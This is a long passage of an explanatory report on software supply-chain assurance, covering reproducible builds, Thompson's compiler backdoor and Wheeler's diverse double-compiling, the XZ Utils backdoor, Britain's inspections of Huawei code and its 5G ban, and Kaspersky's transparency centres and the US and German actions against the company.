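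| Altered build, on the 4th | 04 31 C0 39 F7 0F 91 C0 C3 | 1606 |

The first two builds come from the same source code and check PINs the same way. In the third, someone has changed a single byte from 94 to 91, and the device now accepts any four-digit PIN. All three fingerprints differ, and an inspector cannot tell from the fingerprints alone which difference is dangerous.

To find out, an inspector has to compare the files themselves and explain every difference. That is easy with nine bytes, but in a product with millions, one small change near the beginning can shift everything after it. Wheeler (2010) warned in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that it is "extremely difficult" to show that differences are harmless when an adversary may have introduced them.

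*They don't care about this* (2026) distinguishes two standards for a match. Bit-by-bit reproducibility requires the files to be identical, while semantic reproducibility only requires them to behave identically. HCSEC accepted the semantic standard, which allowed differences it could explain. The bit-by-bit standard requires more work from developers but leaves the inspector much less to judge. If the PIN checker's build used the date of the last source code change instead of today's date, both honest builds would have the same fingerprint, and only the altered build's would differ.

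### The compiler that hides a back door

Even identical fingerprints are not conclusive, because the inspector's own build may be compromised. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) explains how a compiler can insert a back door that appears in no source code.

The attack works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, then use the existing version to build the next one. Thompson, who had helped create the Unix operating system, altered its C compiler in two ways. When the altered compiler compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it added a password he knew. When it compiled its own source code, it added both alterations to the new compiler.

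At this point, anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the trick. But Thompson needed the altered source code only once, to build and install a compromised binary. He could then restore the original source code. Whenever the installed compiler compiled that clean code, it produced another compromised compiler.

A compiler like this could turn the five harmless lines of the PIN checker into a program that accepts 7391. If the vendor and the inspector both used it, both binaries would contain the back door and their fingerprints would match. Inspectors cannot easily avoid the vendor's tools, because they usually need the same compiler to get the same bytes. Huawei, for example, promised to give HCSEC its build environments as well as its code.

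Thompson concluded that no amount of inspecting source code could protect people from code they had reason to distrust. He had read about the idea for the attack in an Air Force study of an earlier operating system. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and the group never detected it.

### Wheeler's answer

Wheeler's paper, first presented in 2005, describes a way to catch such a compiler with a second one. He calls it diverse double-compiling and credits the idea to a short 1998 post by Henry Spencer. Suppose inspectors doubt compiler A. They have what the vendor says is A's source code, and a different compiler, T, from an unrelated developer.

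1. They compile the source code with A. The result should be identical to A. This shows that the build is repeatable, but a compromised compiler can pass because it reproduces itself.
2. They compile the same source code with T, which gives them a new compiler, B. Its bytes will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way. But if the source code really is A's, B should behave as A does.
3. They compile the source code once more, this time with B. Two compilers that behave identically should produce the same output from the same text, so the result, C, should be identical to A.
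4. They compare C with A.

The second and third steps don't use A, so A cannot add anything to C. If A contains code that is missing from its source, the two files will differ, so identical files show that the source code accounts for everything in A.

The inspectors can use T even if it has faults or back doors of its own, as long as it has no trap that affects A's source code in the same way. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers. Wheeler suggests making this less likely by choosing a T that is much older than A or runs on a different kind of computer.

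Wheeler first demonstrated the method on a small C compiler. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), adds a formal proof and demonstrations on three more compilers. One was deliberately corrupted, and another was GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

The method answers Thompson's argument only if the inspectors have the compiler's source code and someone reads it, because a back door written openly there would pass the test. The compiler must also produce the same output every time from the same input. The operating system could contain a similar trap, so Wheeler proposes extending the test to all the software on the machine if necessary.

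He also suggested that government agencies could run such checks on proprietary software and publish the fingerprints, while keeping the source code secret. Any customer, including a hospital that learns almost nothing from Microsoft's programme today, could then check that its copy matched the one the agency had examined.

### How far reproducible builds have spread

Anyone may read the source code of free software, but almost everyone installs a binary that somebody else built, as the Reproducible Builds project points out. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, instructions and build environment can recreate the same binary, bit for bit. Members of Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, launched the project in 2015, according to *Lila* (2026). The project aims to have several independent parties rebuild the same program and compare results, so that users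 need not rely on any one of them.

By May 2026, Debian's testers could reproduce 97.2 percent of the packages in its next release for the most common type of desktop processor, according to Levsen. For two less common types, the figure was about 91 percent. The testers rebuild the packages that Debian distributes, so these figures apply to the software that users install.

That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing ones that are no longer reproducible. Debian allows exceptions, and older packages that never met the standard can stay for now. Levsen called reaching 100 percent "a political decision and nothing technical".

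Debian had worked on this for more than a decade, and other software is often far behind. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) examined about 1,100 build recipes for Docker, a system that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Only 2.7 percent gave identical results without changes. Even with dates standardised, 78.7 percent still produced files with different contents.

Reproducibility can also be lost as software ages. Apps on F-Droid, an app store for free Android software, have become more reproducible over time. But *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) found that many older versions no longer build at all, mostly because components they need are unavailable. A government that may want to check a product years later should therefore store the tools and components along with the source code.

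Most of this progress has been in open-source software, which volunteers can rebuild. Only the vendor and the inspectors it admits can try to rebuild proprietary software.

### Huawei's build process

HCSEC's first attempt failed because it did not have all the code. Huawei's delivery team had been sending only the parts for features that British operators had bought, so the inspectors had been reading incomplete code for years. In December 2016, Huawei promised to supply the full code and to make binary equivalence possible for all its products. It sent the code again during 2017, three months ahead of schedule, and the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that every new package contained more code than before.

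The full code was not enough, because Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. The NCSC and HCSEC asked it to analyse four products from different parts of the company, and all four had the same problem. By the 2018 report, after what the Board called significant effort on all sides, one of the four could be built repeatably into the version Huawei sold. The Board expected the other three to follow by mid-2018, and all remaining products by mid-2020.

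None of the four products went as planned. The first was a piece of broadband equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2019 that no British operator had been able to install its repeatable version, because that version depended on others that were not available in their networks. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three products, but HCSEC had not finished checking them.

The pilots were more useful for showing what was wrong with Huawei's build process. Huawei built its software on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that engineers can easily reset to a clean state. Many of these machines still held source code from earlier builds when a new one started. Engineers had installed some tools several times. Some compilers gave varying results, or optimised the code differently depending on the computer's settings.

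Huawei's version control was also poor. Two components with the same version number could contain significantly different code, and some components reverted to an older version when the product moved to a newer one. A version number therefore did not reliably show whether a product included a particular fix. The NCSC had limited confidence that Huawei itself understood the content of any given build.

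The Board questioned whether the equivalence programme was worth continuing. HCSEC and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch, which would make equivalence routine.

The 2020 report was more positive. HCSEC had verified eight product builds, and Huawei had greatly simplified the build process for some products used in Britain. But the HCSEC Oversight Board still described binary equivalence as "a bespoke project" rather than a result of Huawei's normal process. Each new release might need the same special effort, so the NCSC doubted that the progress would last.

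Huawei promised to provide binary equivalence for the official releases of all products for network operators that it sold into the UK from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board mentioned the promise again in its 2021 report and said that eight product builds had met the standard during 2020, but did not say whether they were the same eight. The report covered events only up to the end of December 2020, which was too early to show whether Huawei kept the promise.

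### What the missing link cost

From 2017 to 2019, HCSEC completed 108 product evaluations. One evaluation does not necessarily correspond to one build, but eight verified builds covered only a small part of that work. For the rest, nobody could show that the source code in Banbury had produced the binaries in British networks.

Even if HCSEC found nothing wrong in a piece of source code, the equipment could still be running different code. Its criticisms were more reliable than its favorable findings, because it also examined binaries, as it did when it counted unsafe functions in the base station software. The disorder in Huawei's builds was a serious finding whatever code the equipment was running.

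Multiple versions of the same product made the task larger. The NCSC wanted Huawei to release the same version of each product to every British operator, so that HCSEC would only have to evaluate it once. But Huawei's patches were so large that they changed a significant part of the product. As a result, four operators had five versions of one 5G base station in 2019.

HCSEC would have had to reproduce five builds to link each of those versions to the equipment in use, because a match for one would have shown nothing about the other four.

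### The XZ Utils back door

Huawei's incomplete deliveries show that inspectors need to know exactly which files went into a build. An attack on open-source software in 2024 showed that this can be uncertain even when the source code is public.

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a back door in the two latest releases of XZ Utils. On some systems, the back door would have let whoever held a secret key run commands remotely.

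Someone using the name Jia Tan planted the harmful code after spending about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer. The attacker hid it in the public repository, inside files that looked like samples for testing the compression. The instructions that extracted the code and added it to the build were only in the release package, the bundle of source files that Linux distributors downloaded to build the software.

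Someone who read only the repository would have missed the step that activated the back door. The difference between the repository and the release package did not look suspicious, because release packages often include extra files generated by tools. The back door had already reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two versions of Linux, when Freund found it.

Reproducible builds alone would not have stopped this attack. Two distributors that built the same compromised package in the same way could have obtained identical binaries, both with the back door. To stop it, they would also have had to compare the package with the repository and account for every file found only in the package. An inspector who receives a copy of a vendor's proprietary code has to make the same comparison, which requires access to the vendor's own repository.

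### A match does not make the code safe

In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board warned that linking source code to a binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". The 4G base station software could have matched its source code and still contained its old OpenSSL flaws.

The Board reported that Huawei made the expected progress on binary equivalence in 2020, but that the quality of its products did not improve overall. Equivalence made HCSEC's findings about those eight builds, including the unfavourable findings, more reliable.

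## Can source code review clear a vendor suspected of serving a foreign state?

HCSEC could match only eight of Huawei's builds to their source code. Kaspersky, by contrast, invites visitors to rebuild its antivirus software and compare the result with the public version. The United States still banned the company's products in 2024, mainly because of what the Russian government could make Kaspersky do in future, and not because of anything inspectors had found in the code. Inspecting existing code cannot resolve that concern.

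### What Kaspersky opened to inspection

Antivirus software has to search a computer's files for malicious ones, and it needs extensive privileges to remove them. It also connects regularly to its maker's servers to download updates and upload suspicious files. A hostile state that controlled the maker could use these abilities to spy.

Fortune reported that Kaspersky lost the retailer Best Buy as well as its federal customers when it was accused of ties to Russian intelligence in 2017. Kaspersky promised that "an internationally recognized authority" would review its source code in early 2018. Kaspersky's own history of its Global Transparency Initiative, published since then, lists several later audits but not that review.

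Since opening its first transparency centre in Zurich, Kaspersky has expanded the network to 13, in Europe, Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. It has closed its centre in the United States. The centres admit regulators and business customers, but Kaspersky says only that it may admit academics, journalists and independent security experts in the future, so university researchers like those who examined California's voting machines cannot count on getting in.

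Visitors choose from three levels of review, named after ski runs. Kaspersky's *Protection beyond detection* describes the "blue piste" as an overview, the "red piste" as an analysis of selected code and the "black piste" as a comprehensive review. The centres in Rome and Utrecht opened with only the blue piste. Kaspersky now offers only the blue piste remotely, so a remote visitor can watch a demonstration of a code review but has to travel to carry one out.

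At the deeper levels, visitors can ask for the source code of every product that customers install on their own computers. Before July 2023, Kaspersky showed the code of only its main products. Visitors can also examine past software updates, the build scripts, the code of the cloud services that receive customers' data, and the detection rules, which are the patterns that Kaspersky's software uses to recognise malicious files.

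The company also moved some of its data processing to Switzerland. In November 2018, two data centres in Zurich began processing suspicious files from European users, and by 2022 they also handled files from the Americas, the Middle East and several Asia-Pacific countries. This answered a concern about where customers' files went, but did not change who wrote the software. In 2018 Kaspersky had also planned to relocate the assembly of its products and updates, and to appoint an independent third party to oversee the arrangement. Its later progress reports do not say that it did either.

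### How much reviewing has taken place

Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* reports 60 reviews of the company's products in the first five years, and 34 visits to its centres in 2022 and 2023. But Kaspersky's *Five years of Transparency* (June 2023) referred to "briefings for nearly 60 requesting parties". If the two figures describe the same events, many of the reviews may have been presentations. Kaspersky has also said that visitors request the blue piste level most often.

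Kaspersky's pages about the centres do not include any visitor's findings. The website of its transparency programme carries testimonials from government cyber security agencies in Vietnam, India, Indonesia and Thailand. But Kaspersky lists them as participants in its training courses, so their testimonials are not evidence that they inspected the code and found it clean.

Outside auditors have examined Kaspersky's procedures more regularly. Since 2019, an accounting firm has checked how Kaspersky develops and releases its detection rules, and concluded that the company's controls protect the rules from unauthorised changes. Such controls can stop a rogue employee or an intruder, but they would be much less useful if the Russian government ordered Kaspersky's managers to change a rule, because the managers could authorise the change.

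### A study that ranked nobody

Kaspersky's website says that an independent study ranked it highest of 14 security companies across 60 criteria for transparency. The study, the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025), contains no ranking and explains that one "would not meaningfully reflect the complexity of the subject".

The chamber, which represents businesses in western Austria, commissioned the study. MCI, a university in Innsbruck, worked with lawyers to review the companies' contracts and policies. AV-Comparatives, a company that tests antivirus products, recorded the data the products sent and helped write the report. One of its founders also speaks for the chamber's group of IT security experts. Nothing in the study indicates that Kaspersky paid for it.

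Kaspersky produced the favourable score itself. It divided the study into 60 categories and said that it exceeded industry standards in 18 and met them in 39, for a total of 57. According to its *Calculation methodology for the whitepaper “Protection beyond detection”*, Kaspersky counted itself as exceeding the standard if it followed a practice that no more than 11 of the 14 companies followed, or if its product was not seen sending a type of data that many of the others sent. The document does not give totals for the other 13 companies.

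The testers did not see Kaspersky's product transmit six of the 18 categories of data, including a device's serial number. The study warned against reading too much into such results, because encryption hid some of the traffic and a product might send the data at another time.

Most of the other categories record what a company discloses or promises. A company with a transparency centre gets credit for advertising it, regardless of what visitors find there. The researchers read contracts and websites and watched network traffic, but did not inspect source code. They reported that Kaspersky's practices did not deviate from those of the other companies. This finding is mildly reassuring about how the product normally behaves, but governments were worried about what it might do under orders.

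### Germany's warning

In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned about Kaspersky's antivirus software and recommended that users switch to other products. BSI (2022) pointed out that antivirus software has far-reaching privileges and needs a permanent, encrypted connection to its maker's servers, and that customers cannot check this connection.

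The BSI described several ways a Russian company could become dangerous. It could carry out an attack itself, or the state could force it to attack against its will. Attackers could also spy on the company without its knowledge, or use it as a tool against its own customers. Only the first requires a disloyal company, so the other dangers would remain even if an inspection could prove that Kaspersky was honest.

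The BSI did not ban the software. It advised businesses to plan its replacement carefully, since a company that simply switched off its antivirus protection might be defenceless against ordinary attacks.

Kaspersky (2022) replied that the BSI had acted "on political grounds" and not on a technical assessment of its products. The BSI had not claimed to have found a flaw in the code, so the dispute was mainly about whether a company's location was a legitimate reason to warn people.

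The German courts initially sided with the BSI. An administrative court in Cologne refused Kaspersky's urgent application on April 1, and a higher court confirmed that the warning was lawful, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*. In June, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint because the main proceedings in the lower courts were not finished, so its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022) did not decide whether the warning was justified.

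After the American ban in 2024, the BSI said its warning still applied but that Germany was not considering a ban on sales, as heise online's *BSI* reported. Kaspersky's *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposes changing the law to limit the BSI's warnings to vulnerabilities that a patch can fix, and to remove each warning after six months. Under such a rule the BSI could not have warned about Kaspersky, because no patch can change which government has power over a company.

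### Why the United States banned the software

The American decision took almost three years. The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to the Commerce Department in August 2021. Commerce demanded documents, met the company, and then proposed a ban in October 2023. Kaspersky responded in January 2024 with objections and proposed safeguards. In June, Commerce rejected both and prohibited new sales from July 20 and updates from September 29. It exempted purely informational services, such as training and threat reports.

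The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), which the Commerce Department published through one of its agencies, accepts that the products might protect individual customers well. The department was asking whether Russia could use them against the United States. It does not allege in the published text that Kaspersky had already done any of the things it feared. It gave three grounds for the ban:

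| The department's concern | Kaspersky's answer | Why the department rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia has legal power over the company | Change its American operations and staffing | Employees abroad, including in Russia, could still reach customers' systems |
| The software could give Americans' data to Russia | Staff in Russia see only data that is not linked to individuals; further technical safeguards | Managers could change the data policies at will, and engineers could get around them by designing vulnerabilities into the code |
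| The company could install malicious software or withhold updates | Existing protections against malicious code; further technical safeguards | Kaspersky could help attackers without changing its code, and the safeguards did not address withheld updates or misuse of the software's deep access |

The last ground is the furthest outside what a source code review could cover. Kaspersky learns which devices run which programs, and its worldwide scanning makes it well placed to discover vulnerabilities in other companies' software. It could pass both kinds of information to Russian hackers without changing its own code. It could also delay the detection rule for new malicious software so that selected customers were unprotected when the attack came.

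The department objected that none of the safeguards for customer data was "completely effective", a standard that most security measures do not meet. It put its detailed reply to Kaspersky in a confidential appendix because the reply contained the company's business information. Outsiders can therefore read the department's conclusions about the safeguards but not most of the analysis behind them.

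Kaspersky (2024) attributed the ban to the "geopolitical climate" and said the department had not evaluated the integrity of its products. The determination partly supports this account, since two of its main premises are that Russia is an adversary and that Kaspersky is subject to Russian law. But a government that fears what a foreign state may order a vendor to do has to consider that state's powers and intentions, which can't be found in the source code.

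### Why clean code today is not enough

The American and German decisions rest on much the same argument:

1. A review covers the source code as it stood on a particular date.
2. The vendor keeps changing the product through updates, and can change detection rules daily.
3. The vendor's government can order it to make a harmful change tomorrow.
4. A clean review today therefore cannot show that the product will be safe tomorrow.

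Visitors to Kaspersky's centres can examine old updates as well as current code, which slightly weakens the first step. They might find a malicious update, but only after customers had installed it.

The second step is especially strong for antivirus software. If inspectors had checked the PIN checker and matched it to the binary in a device that could never receive updates, their findings would stay valid for as long as the device was in use. An antivirus program that never received updates would soon miss most new threats, so customers cannot avoid the problem by staying on the version that inspectors approved.

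Whether the third step holds depends on the country. The Commerce Department found that Russian law compels companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that Kaspersky did not dispute its duty to comply with requests from the FSB. Kaspersky publishes counts of the requests it receives. It reported 42 in the first half of 2025, from Russia and Brazil, and said all of them sought technical information rather than personal data. These figures are Kaspersky's own account of how it has handled past requests, and they cannot show how it would respond to a more serious order during a conflict.

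The argument does not show that Russia will give such an order, or that Kaspersky would obey it. Kaspersky has a strong reason to resist, because it would lose many foreign customers if anyone caught it attacking them. The argument also applies to vendors in other countries whose governments can compel them, so China could say much the same about Windows. A buyer therefore has to judge which governments it trusts and how much damage the product could do, and reviewing the source code helps with neither judgment.

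A review can still make some kinds of sabotage harder. It might uncover a back door already in the code, particularly a crude one. A vendor that expects inspectors also has to hide its back doors more carefully, though a capable vendor can hide them quite well.

### Back doors disguised as mistakes

A saboteur who wanted to weaken the PIN checker could remove a single character from its second line:

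```
    if (entered = stored)
```

In C, two equals signs compare two numbers, but one equals sign copies the number on the right into the variable on the left. This line therefore replaces whatever the user typed with the correct PIN. The program treats any result other than zero as a match, so the device opens for everyone unless its owner chose 0000. This mistake is common enough that many compilers warn about it, so an inspector who found it might well think it was an accident.

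Anyone who tested the device would notice the problem quickly, so a careful saboteur would put the error somewhere that testers rarely look. In 2003, an intruder did this to a copy of the Linux source code, adding two lines that seemed to reject an unusual request if it came from the system's administrator. Because one equals sign was missing, the lines would instead have given the administrator's powers to any program that made the request. The developers caught the change because it wasn't in their main record of approved changes.

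That safeguard would not catch an employee whose job is to change the code, just as it would not have caught the trusted contributor who planted the back door in XZ Utils. The Underhanded C Contest, first held in 2005, had programmers compete at this kind of deception, rewarding malicious programs that could pass a careful inspection and would look like honest mistakes if found.

Some accidental flaws are as useful to an attacker as a back door. Kaspersky once paid outside researchers $23,000 for reporting a flaw that could have let an attacker run any program on a customer's computer with system privileges. It says it fixed the flaw promptly, and there is no evidence that anyone planted it. But if a Russian agency had wanted a way into customers' computers, a flaw like this would have provided one, and Kaspersky could have called it a mistake.

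The number and type of flaws can provide some evidence of intent. When the NCSC attributed Huawei's defects to poor engineering rather than state interference, it could draw on years of findings across many products. Inspectors would have much less evidence of intent if they found a single well-placed flaw in otherwise careful code.

### Would continuous review solve the problem?

Kaspersky's *A shield of trust* describes the company's proposed answer to the argument from updates. An independent organisation that reported to a local regulator would continuously review Kaspersky's code and updates. The reviewer would have the full source code with its history, and a copy of Kaspersky's build environment for checking the binaries. In the strictest version, no update would reach customers until the reviewer had approved and signed it.

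This is a much stronger safeguard than a visit to a transparency centre. A reviewer who examined each update before its release could block an obviously malicious one, even if the Russian state had ordered it. Nobody would have to assume that code inspected one month was still in use the next. The offer would also have given the reviewer more control than HCSEC had, since HCSEC could not stop an operator from installing a product.

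But the reviewer would have to work quickly and thoroughly. Careful reading is slow, as California's reviewers found, and detection rules may change every day. If the reviewer takes a week to approve a rule, customers spend that week without protection from the threat it detects. If the reviewer approves rules within minutes, it has to rely mostly on automated checks, which a disguised vulnerability is more likely to pass.

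Even a perfect reviewer could block only what Kaspersky sent. The reviewer could not make the company write a detection rule for a Russian intelligence agency's new spying program. It could insist that all customers receive the same updates at the same time, which would make it harder to single out victims. But if Kaspersky left a rule out for everyone, the reviewer would have to discover the spying program independently to know that anything was missing.

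Customer data raises a similar difficulty because Kaspersky's software has to upload some suspicious files to identify new threats. The Commerce Department feared the company could adjust its threat indicators to search for sensitive information. Kaspersky offered to process data locally, restrict access by employees elsewhere, and let a reviewer periodically check what the company received. These measures would reduce the risk, but a periodic check might come after a valuable file had left the country.

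Kaspersky complained that the department "simply ignored" its proposal. The department said it had considered the company's measures individually and together. Its public determination does not discuss a reviewer with the power to block updates or explain why that safeguard would have failed. The department's objections that Kaspersky could withhold updates or pass information to hackers would still apply, because Kaspersky could do either without sending customers malicious code.

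The department also said that changing Kaspersky's American operations would achieve little "without severing" their ties to its foreign operations. Kaspersky was willing to hire more local staff to analyse threats and write detection rules. To remove the dependence on Russia altogether, those staff would also have had to take over the software's development, its updates and its customers' data, and American customers would then effectively have been buying from a different company.

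## Why did Britain order Huawei out of its 5G networks despite the inspections?

In January 2020, the British government decided to let Huawei supply part of the country's 5G networks. In July, it decided that operators must remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The Oversight Board published no new findings about Huawei's code between the two decisions. The biggest change in those six months was an American rule about who could make chips for Huawei.

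### January: Huawei stays, with limits

The January decision concluded a review of telecommunications suppliers that began in October 2018. The government classed Huawei as a "high risk vendor", a label based partly on the quality of a company's engineering, but also on things inspectors cannot learn from source code, such as the security laws of the company's home country, its relationship with that country's state, and the state's ability to carry out cyber attacks.

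Ministers Oliver Dowden and Ben Wallace defended the decision to a parliamentary committee in April. Their submission, *The Security of 5G*, from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Ministry of Defence, explains the limits on Huawei. Operators could not use its equipment in the core, the part of a network that runs services nationwide and handles large amounts of confidential data. Older networks keep the core in a couple of places, but 5G operators may spread its functions across several hundred data centres to reduce delays. The NCSC therefore defined the core by what the equipment does, so that Huawei could not take over core functions at the edge of the network.

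Huawei could supply up to 35 percent of the access network, which connects phones and other devices. The cap was meant to keep Britain from depending too heavily on one risky supplier. The ministers accepted that technical safeguards alone could not solve that problem. Only Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson supplied this equipment in Britain, so a complete ban would have left operators with two suppliers. The ministers called this limited choice a market failure and said they eventually wanted to do without high-risk vendors.

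HCSEC was one of the reasons for keeping Huawei. The ministers wrote that its insight had helped ensure that Britain could have 5G without "an unmanageable risk" to national security. An operator could use Huawei's equipment only under an NCSC-approved plan for managing the risks, and that plan included HCSEC's continued work.

By then, the Oversight Board had given only "limited assurance" two years running. The government was relying on the inspectors' knowledge of what was wrong with Huawei's products rather than on a favourable verdict. Ministers said the new controls would make Huawei's equipment about as safe to use as other vendors'. This claim was hard to check because nobody had published a comparable inspection of Nokia or Ericsson.

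The United States and Australia had already banned Huawei from their networks. The ministers said Britain's approach suited its own circumstances, including its unusually thorough understanding of the risk, and that other countries could not easily copy it.

### July: Huawei must go

The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which meant that American companies needed a licence to supply it with goods, software or technology. Huawei could still design its own chips and have them made abroad. In May 2020, the US government cut off much of this supply by requiring a licence for foreign factories that used American technology to make chips to Huawei's designs.

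The NCSC reviewed the effects, and the government announced its new policy on July 14. Operators could not buy new 5G equipment from Huawei after the end of 2020 and had until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

| | January 2020 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the network | No Huawei equipment | No Huawei equipment |
| 5G access network | Up to 35 percent | None after 2027 |
| New 5G equipment | Allowed within the cap | No purchases after 2020 |
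| The NCSC's view of assurance | Adequate, with HCSEC's help | Doubtful for some future products |

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the NCSC was concerned that the American rule would reduce its own and HCSEC's ability to provide "sufficient assurance for some products". Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said publicly at the time that Huawei would have to redesign its products around different components. He expected the redesigned products to have more security and reliability problems.

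A change of chip can force inspectors to redo much of their work. If Huawei moved the PIN checker to a different type of processor, the five lines of source code could stay the same, but the compiler would translate them into different bytes, and the inspectors would have to match the source code to the binary again. Huawei would also have to rewrite the base station software that was written specifically for the old chips, and HCSEC would have to examine the new version. HCSEC was already struggling to match builds, so it was poorly equipped to inspect many hurried redesigns.

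### Sanctions on the inspectors

HCSEC was a business unit of Huawei's British company, so the Entity List also applied to the inspectors. They had to wait for tools, and the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the listing affected their productivity in 2020. The United States tightened its sanctions that year.

On November 1, 2020, Huawei transferred HCSEC to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a new company that was not on the Entity List. Huawei and the NCSC had agreed on the transfer as "the only option to sustain HCSEC's operation". The company existed only to hold HCSEC, and Huawei still owned it indirectly. The safeguards for the inspectors' independence stayed the same, and Ernst & Young continued to audit them.

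American sanctions on Huawei would probably have disrupted the inspectors' work much less if GCHQ, rather than Huawei, had employed them, as the Intelligence and Security Committee wanted. Nobody seems to have considered this risk when Britain debated the arrangement in 2013.

### Had inspection failed?

One explanation for the ban is that ten years of inspection had not made Huawei's equipment safe enough. HCSEC still could not link most of the code it read to the equipment in use, and the Oversight Board saw little improvement in how Huawei developed software. Many politicians also doubted that Britain could manage the risk. In March 2020, nearly 40 Conservative MPs, led by former party leader Iain Duncan Smith, rebelled against the government to try to remove high-risk vendors from 5G.

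But the government already knew about the failings of Huawei's software in January, when it decided to cap the company's role rather than ban it. Those failings help explain the cap, but not why the government replaced it with a ban six months later.

### Did the findings justify a ban?

The ban can also be seen as a success for inspection. On this view, HCSEC did its job by showing that Huawei's engineering was poor, and the government acted on the evidence. The NCSC had already made a similar argument about HCSEC's critical reports. Those reports also gave the NCSC a detailed understanding of how Huawei built software, so it had good reason to doubt that the company could redesign its products quickly and safely.

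If the government had mainly been punishing Huawei for bad code, it probably would not have started with 5G. The ban applied to 5G but let Huawei's equipment stay in fixed broadband networks, even though HCSEC had found critical vulnerabilities in the fixed-access products in 2019. The NCSC also thought Huawei's 5G products were slightly better than its older 4G ones.

The NCSC also continued to value inspection after the ban. It told the HCSEC Oversight Board that HCSEC would remain "an essential component" in managing the risks of Huawei's remaining equipment, but the Board expected operators to submit far fewer new products for evaluation.

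### Did Britain simply follow the United States?

The timing suggests that American policy led to the ban, but accounts differ on how. Levy and the NCSC thought the American rule had changed the technical situation, because Huawei could no longer keep making the products that HCSEC understood. Vince Cable, business secretary from 2010 to 2015, said in 2022 that Britain had banned Huawei because the Americans told it to, not because of security.

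Cable had left Parliament before the decision, so he was not describing discussions he had taken part in. American pressure had also failed in January, when the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, visited London and the government still kept Huawei. Asked about politics, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Ministry of Defence said in their April submission that the January decision rested first on the NCSC's security advice. They wrote this before the new American rule, so their answer does not cover the July decision.

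The NCSC's reasoning explains the ban on new purchases much better than the removal of existing equipment. The base stations already on British masts contained chips made before the rule took effect, and HCSEC could go on inspecting their software. Huawei might have struggled to supply spare parts or replacements, and much of the equipment would have worn out within seven years anyway. But if the government's reasons had been purely technical, it could have let operators keep the old equipment until it needed replacing. It probably set a fixed date partly to please Washington and its own backbenchers.

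The American rule best explains the timing of the ban, and the NCSC's concern about assurance was a genuine reason to respond to the rule. HCSEC's findings made a ban more likely, because they gave Britain little confidence that Huawei could cope with the rule. Without the rule, Huawei would probably have kept its 35 percent for some time. The case is therefore weak evidence that inspectors' findings can remove a vendor from the market, and better evidence that a government's confidence in a product can depend on supply chains and foreign laws that its inspectors do not control.

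### The end of the public reports

The HCSEC Oversight Board's June 2021 report was the last the government published, but the Board did not present it as final. Huawei had confirmed that HCSEC would continue on the existing model in 2021, and the Board had extended Ernst & Young's audit contract.

By mid-2023, nearly two years had passed without another report. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeated the Telegraph's claim that Nadine Dorries, culture secretary until September 2022, had decided to shelve the next one. Duncan Smith asked why the government was withholding the reports. The responsible department did not immediately comment and Huawei declined to, so the reason remains unclear.

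The Board's terms of reference required an annual report to the National Security Adviser, but did not require publication. The adviser would pass copies to the National Security Council and a summary to the chairman of the Intelligence and Security Committee, and could decide whether to distribute the report more widely. The government had chosen to publish the reports for seven years, and it could stop without changing any rule.

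The government later closed the Board. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it had replaced the Board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The exact date of the closure and the details of the new arrangements are unclear. Operators had seats on the Board, so moving its work inside a department may have reduced their role.

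It is also unclear whether HCSEC still inspects equipment. City AM reported in 2023 that work was continuing in Banbury, but the Board's closure could have changed that. Huawei's equipment has remained in British networks, and old equipment still receives software updates that someone should check.

The public therefore cannot tell whether Huawei kept its promise of binary equivalence, whether it improved its software development, or whether the operators dealt with the remaining circuit boards that ran the old operating system. The government may know what happened, but other countries that use Huawei's products can no longer learn from it.

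### From advice to a legal order

The 2020 decisions were at first only advice to operators. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the power to enforce them, and in October 2022 the government issued a direction that legally required operators to remove Huawei's equipment. Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024) records that a minister, Chris Bryant, told Parliament two years later that the direction contained twelve requirements and that two deadlines remained, at the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

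Bryant said the government was working with the operators to monitor compliance, but did not say what they had to finish by the end of 2025. The government does not appear to have confirmed publicly whether they met that deadline, which has now passed. The final date for removing Huawei from 5G is still the end of 2027.

### Blocking a supplier without naming it

In August 2026, the government proposed similar powers over suppliers to many other industries, including energy, water, transport, health and data centres. It proposed them as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had passed the House of Commons in June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

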